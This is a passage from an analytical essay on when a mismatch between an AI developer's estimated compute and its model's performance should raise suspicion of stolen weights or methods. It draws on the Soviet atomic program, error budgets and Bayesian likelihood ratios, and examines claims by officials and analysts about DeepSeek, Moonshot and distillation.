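Participants have had reasons to overstate their own part. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov rejected the claim that spies had been responsible for the bomb, but Khariton was defending his life's work. A senior Russian intelligence official had less reason to play down the spies' role, and he too said that physicists had done most of the work, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*. The full extent of the spying emerged slowly. Historians did not identify Oscar Seborer, a fourth Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, until 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan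 Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The early Soviet test was poor evidence of how much the spies had contributed. Much of the surprise arose because analysts had misdated the first reactor, underestimated future uranium supplies and underrated Soviet scientists and engineers. Analysts can make similar mistakes about AI developers. A count of domestic resources would miss uranium from East Germany, just as it would miss chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. The Soviets made up for poor ore with labor, much as a developer can make up for slow chips by using more of them. In both cases, the governments that imposed export controls also had a reason to believe the controls were working.

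The stolen bomb design is a good parallel for stolen training methods because the Soviets still needed a reactor and its fuel, much as a developer with a rival's methods still needs chips. The Soviet case suggests that such a theft can be valuable and still explain less than half of the gap between what observers expected and what happened. But one case can't show how much of such a gap theft usually explains, and a year saved on a bomb can't be converted into an amount of training compute saved.

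Success is also harder to judge in AI. A nuclear explosion leaves little doubt that a bomb works, while a model's apparent lead can depend on which benchmarks its developer chose. The Soviet case also has no close equivalent to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, often to millions of questions. However, analysts of Chinese AI have better evidence in some respects, because they can download many of the models and read their developers' papers, whereas the Soviets kept their whole program secret.

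The comparison is weakest for stolen weights. A spy who copied the plans of a bomb still needed plutonium, but a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and can duplicate it at almost no cost. The nearest equivalent in 1949 would have been an inexhaustible supply of stolen plutonium. The debris from the Soviet test came from a plutonium bomb, and nobody has shown that the Soviets stole plutonium in any useful quantity. They must therefore have had the uranium and the reactor to make it, whatever the American estimates implied. When an AI developer appears to have too little compute for its model, it doesn't follow that the developer has more than estimated, because someone else's chips may have trained the model.

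## How far a mismatch should raise suspicion of theft

A mismatch is evidence of theft only if thieves produce mismatches more often than honest developers do. Nobody has measured either frequency, but rough figures are enough to show how strongly a tenfold gap can support a suspicion of theft. In the calculations below, theft means stealing weights or methods. Distillation counts as a competing explanation because a developer can distill a model without stealing either.

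### R1 and o1

Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1's at about 4 × 10^25, a tenfold difference between two models with similar scores. It calls the o1 figure, which is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute, a "speculative guesstimate".

Ordinary causes could account for the whole difference. The table shows one possible combination.

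| Cause | Factor | Gap left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 10 |
| Four months of catch-up at 10× a year | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Distillation that halves the compute needed | 2 | 2.3 |
| Overestimate of o1's compute | 2.3 | 1 |

The last row would mean that o1 took about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That would be a small error for such an uncertain estimate, since Epoch AI's database allows a factor of about 31 either way for estimates it grades "speculative". The combination is also possible without distillation if DeepSeek was more efficient than usual.

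This shows only that DeepSeek could have built R1 without theft. If a stolen recipe that doubled DeepSeek's efficiency replaced distillation in the table, the factors would still multiply to ten. The estimate of o1's compute could also be too low. If OpenAI used as much compute on post-training as on the base model, o1 took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the gap to explain is a factor of 20.

Anson Ho doubts that developers competing at the frontier can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. DeepSeek had an easier task, because o1 was already four months old when R1 came out, and R1 matched it only on some benchmarks. Ho also allows for exceptions when a breakthrough such as reasoning models arrives, and R1 came out during that one.

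### An error budget for honest developers

An error budget lists the reasons an honest developer's model might deviate from the usual curve of performance against compute, and gives how large a deviation each could cause. These factors multiply, so it is easier to add their base-10 logarithms. A tenfold gap is 1 log unit and a twofold gap is about 0.3. The sizes in the table are standard deviations, and about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average. These values are illustrative guesses.

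| Source of deviation | Standard deviation (log units) | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the compute estimate | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Unseen inputs, such as hidden chips or purchased data | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Differences in efficiency | 0.35 | 2.2 |
| Distillation | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| All four combined | 0.59 | 3.8 |

Independent deviations partly cancel, so the combined figure comes from adding their squares:

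√(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.35² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.59

If the deviations follow a bell curve, 95% of honest developers lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, which is 1.15 log units, or a factor of about 14 in either direction. About one honest developer in 23 would show a tenfold gap or more.

Real models vary by a similar amount. Mertens and colleagues measured a spread that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.63 on a broad knowledge test and 0.89 on difficult mathematics. The mathematics figure would widen the factor from 14 to about 54.

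Unseen inputs and distillation can only widen the gap. Hidden chips, for example, can make a developer look more efficient than it is, but never less. A symmetrical bell curve is therefore wrong for these two rows. With both treated as one-sided, the average honest developer has a gap of about three, one in seven has a gap of ten or more, and the 95% range is lopsided, from about 0.4 to 27. These figures assume that the models used to draw the curve did not benefit from unseen inputs or distillation. If they benefited equally on average, the shift disappears.

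The budget also assumes that the analyst compares a model with a curve based on many others. Comparing R1 with o1 alone is much less reliable. If "speculative" means the same for o1 as it does in Epoch AI's database, the standard deviation of the compute estimate rises from 0.2 to about 0.9, and the factor that covers 95% of cases rises from 14 to about 120. Comparing R1 with nine American models is more reliable. That comparison gave a gap of 16, or about 6 without three models that had gained little from their compute. In the symmetrical budget, one honest developer in 50 would reach a gap of 16, and one in 11 would reach 6.

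### From a gap to a probability

A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing some evidence if a suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. Bayes' rule uses it to update the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that before seeing a developer's model, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is using stolen weights or methods, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a tenfold gap is twice as likely with theft as without it, the odds become 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%. The probability of theft has nearly doubled, but the developer is still more than four times as likely to be innocent.

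A likelihood ratio of two is reasonable for stolen methods. If a stolen recipe doubles a developer's efficiency, other causes have to supply only a factor of five to produce a tenfold gap. In the symmetrical budget, a factor of five is 2.1 times as likely as a factor of ten. If the recipe tripled efficiency, the ratio would be 2.9.

A performance gap may count slightly against a suspicion that weights were stolen, because a copied model normally performs as expected from its original training compute.

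The probability before the evidence matters as much as the likelihood ratio:

| Probability before | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 46% | 68% | 90% |

A 10% starting probability may be too high for weight theft, because nobody has publicly identified a frontier model built on stolen weights. It is far too low for distillation by the accused Chinese companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic have account records. An analyst who already gives distillation an 80% probability would raise it to 89% after seeing a tenfold gap, assuming a likelihood ratio of two. People who call distillation theft can reach a high probability of "theft" this way, but most of it comes from the account records.

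Direct evidence has a much larger effect. If a server log is 50 times as likely to exist if theft occurred as if it didn't, the log alone raises the probability of theft from 10% to 85%. Adding the tenfold gap raises it to 92%, if the two pieces of evidence are independent.

A surprising result is weak evidence of theft when the forecast was poor. American analysts in 1949 had underestimated the Soviet program so badly that a bomb test earlier than they predicted was likely even without spies.

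### Choosing the most impressive developer

Observers notice whichever developer has the most surprising model, rather than choosing one at random and then measuring its gap. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With the spread in the symmetrical budget, that is 0.9 log units, so the most impressive of ten honest developers would show a gap of about eightfold by chance. In 36% of such groups, at least one developer would reach tenfold. Among 50 honest developers, the most impressive would show a gap of about 21-fold on average.

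The chance that a developer with a large gap is honest depends on more than how rare such gaps are among honest developers. If only one honest developer in 23 has a gap as large as the one observed, it doesn't follow that this developer has about a 4% chance of being honest. With enough developers, at least one honest one will probably have a gap that large.

The likelihood ratio for a developer stays the same, because it already compares how likely a gap of that size is for a thief and for an honest developer. But the starting probability should be what the analyst would have given before the developer attracted attention. Raising it because everyone now suspects the company would count the same gap twice.

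### How officials and analysts have used the argument

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on China, concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation, and cited reports that it used tens of thousands of restricted chips. According to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*, the committee had met with American industry leaders and received the results of an internal OpenAI review. It also had an estimate from SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to 60,000 Nvidia chips. The committee therefore had better evidence of distillation than R1's low reported cost. But the two findings are competing explanations for R1's performance, since a developer with 60,000 chips could do more of its own research and would need a rival's answers less.

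OpenAI also told the committee that R1's reasoning had structures and phrases consistent with those of OpenAI's models. This is more specific evidence of theft than a compute gap, because better chips or engineering would not make a model sound like OpenAI's. The resemblance might still come from training on OpenAI output posted online.

The House Select Committee on China made a much broader claim in its April 2026 report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. It wrote that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without Western equipment, chips and memory, and capabilities stolen from American developers. A footnote describes frontier capability as "still a function of raw compute" and puts China's deficit at "orders of magnitude". This is close to the premise that a model this good must take a great deal of compute, and it allows for no exceptions.

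The size of the deficit depends on whether the committee meant chip manufacturing or installed compute. The same report puts the advantage of the United States and its partners in manufacturing advanced chips at 170 to 180 times, after adjusting for quality and defects. Epoch AI estimates that their advantage in installed compute, which developers use to train models, is only about seven to one. The committee also says that it uses "steal" broadly, to include some conduct that existing law doesn't clearly cover, so its claim doesn't imply that anyone copied weights or secret documents.

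Three months before that report, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had publicized an explanation for DeepSeek's efficiency that involves no theft. In a January 2026 letter, he wrote that Nvidia's records showed its staff had helped DeepSeek achieve "major training efficiency gains", according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. One example in the records was V3's 2.788 million chip-hours. An outsider would not see a chip supplier's expert help and could easily mistake its effects for those of a stolen method.

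Officials have often offered several explanations at once. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that David Sacks told Fox News DeepSeek was "squeezing more juice" out of older chips, and that he also cited evidence of distillation. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using restricted chips. He also accused it of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Both accusations could be true, but each leaves less of Kimi K3's performance for the other to explain.

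Just Security attributes R1's "apparent efficiency gap" partly to distillation, citing the developers' disclosures about accounts, but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a given campaign improved a model. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, distillation "might explain" how Chinese developers nearly match American ones with less compute, but it is probably only part of the reason, because the Chinese developers' technical reports describe genuine innovations.

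Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, argues that Kimi K3 came so close to the best American models that distillation alone is a less convincing explanation, and that China's talent and resources must matter too. This is sound, since distillation usually leaves a student model somewhat behind its teacher. But either talent or stolen methods could account for the rest of the performance, so the argument doesn't help to tell them apart.

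Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, also argues that Chinese progress would not stop or slow substantially without American models, though he accepts that their answers give a developer a good start in training a model to reason. A lasting loss of access to American models would test his claim better than any compute estimate. If Chinese developers soon fell further behind with no change in their chip supply, distillation had probably mattered a great deal.

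Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could cause this, because technical skills may be easier to extract. But CNAS, which wants the US government to act against distillation, acknowledges that a developer's own choices about where to spend its resources produce "identical signatures". A company with few chips has good reason to concentrate on skills that customers will pay for. If the pattern is equally likely under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is one, and the pattern should not change how strongly anyone suspects theft.

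CNAS also points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's capabilities, others can distill that developer's model. A company's model could therefore perform better than its compute would suggest because of Claude's answers, even if the company never queried Claude.

### When a gap is stronger evidence

Ordinary variation is a poor explanation for a very large gap. In the symmetrical budget, only about one honest developer in 3,000 would show a hundredfold gap. But a stolen recipe that doubled efficiency would still leave a factor of 50 to explain, and the likelihood ratio for that theft would be only about five. The developer has more likely misreported its training tokens, perhaps to hide undeclared chips or copied weights. A bell curve can also badly underestimate how often extreme cases occur. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97%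 of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

A sudden gap is more suspicious than one that a developer has always had, because lasting advantages such as skilled staff or a hidden cluster would have helped its earlier models too. If a company's earlier models performed normally for their compute and the next one shows a tenfold gap a few months later, something has changed, which could be a theft, a new research team or a new technique. R1 does not fit this pattern well. DeepSeek-V3 already had a gap of 9.3 against the American models, so R1's gap of 16 was only 1.7 times as large, and the change to a reasoning model could explain the increase.

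If a developer shows a large gap repeatedly, luck and one-off estimation errors become less plausible explanations. Two independent tenfold gaps, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.1, would raise a 10% probability of stolen methods to 33%. But successive models from one company share staff, data and often a base model, so the second gap should raise the probability by less than this. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a pre-training run and hardly count as two cases. Honest skill, hidden chips or continued distillation would explain a lasting advantage at least as well as theft would.

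The best evidence would be a supply gap that remained after a full count of the developer's chips. With a company's accounts, rental contracts and electricity bills, investigators might estimate its available compute with a standard deviation of 0.15 log units and the model's training compute with one of 0.2. The combined standard deviation would be 0.25, and 95% of honest developers would appear to have a gap of no more than about threefold. A tenfold gap would be four standard deviations from zero, and if the errors followed a bell curve, the probability of one that large would be about one in 30,000. Estimation error would then be a very unlikely explanation, and part of the training probably took place on someone else's chips. If comparisons with published models ruled out reused open weights, stolen weights would be a serious possibility.

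No outsider has such a count for DeepSeek or Moonshot. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) recommends looking at power consumption, materials and staffing, because working back from a finished model to its hardware is slow and expensive. Its analysts calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s. They had no way to determine whether DeepSeek had stolen weights, but considered it unlikely because they saw no secondary signs. They thought distillation was likely because the technique is common and useful, and neither conclusion depended on a mismatch.

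### Thefts that leave no gap

A company with plenty of chips can steal a model without creating any mismatch. For example, a company with 100,000 H100s could copy a model whose pre-training took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In 90 days at 35% utilization, its chips could perform about 11 times that many operations, so there is no supply gap. There is no performance gap either, because the model performs as its compute predicts. If the company also keeps the weights secret, the victim can't compare them with its own.

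Stolen methods are also easy to miss, especially if the thief was inefficient to begin with. A developer whose models perform as if trained with a fifth of the compute actually used could double its efficiency with a stolen recipe and still look worse than average. Google uncovered Linwei Ding's theft without examining any model's performance.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers used a stolen recipe that doubled their efficiency. In the symmetrical budget, flagging every tenfold gap would catch about 12 of the 100 thieves. It would also flag about 39 of the 900 honest developers, so roughly three quarters of the suspects would be innocent. Lowering the threshold to fivefold would catch about 25 thieves but flag about 105 honest developers.

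The absence of a large gap is therefore almost no evidence of innocence. If an analyst initially puts the probability of this kind of theft at 10% and then finds a gap of less than tenfold, the probability falls only to about 9.3%. Few people make the calculation for a developer with a large, well-known stock of chips, because a good model from such a company is expected.
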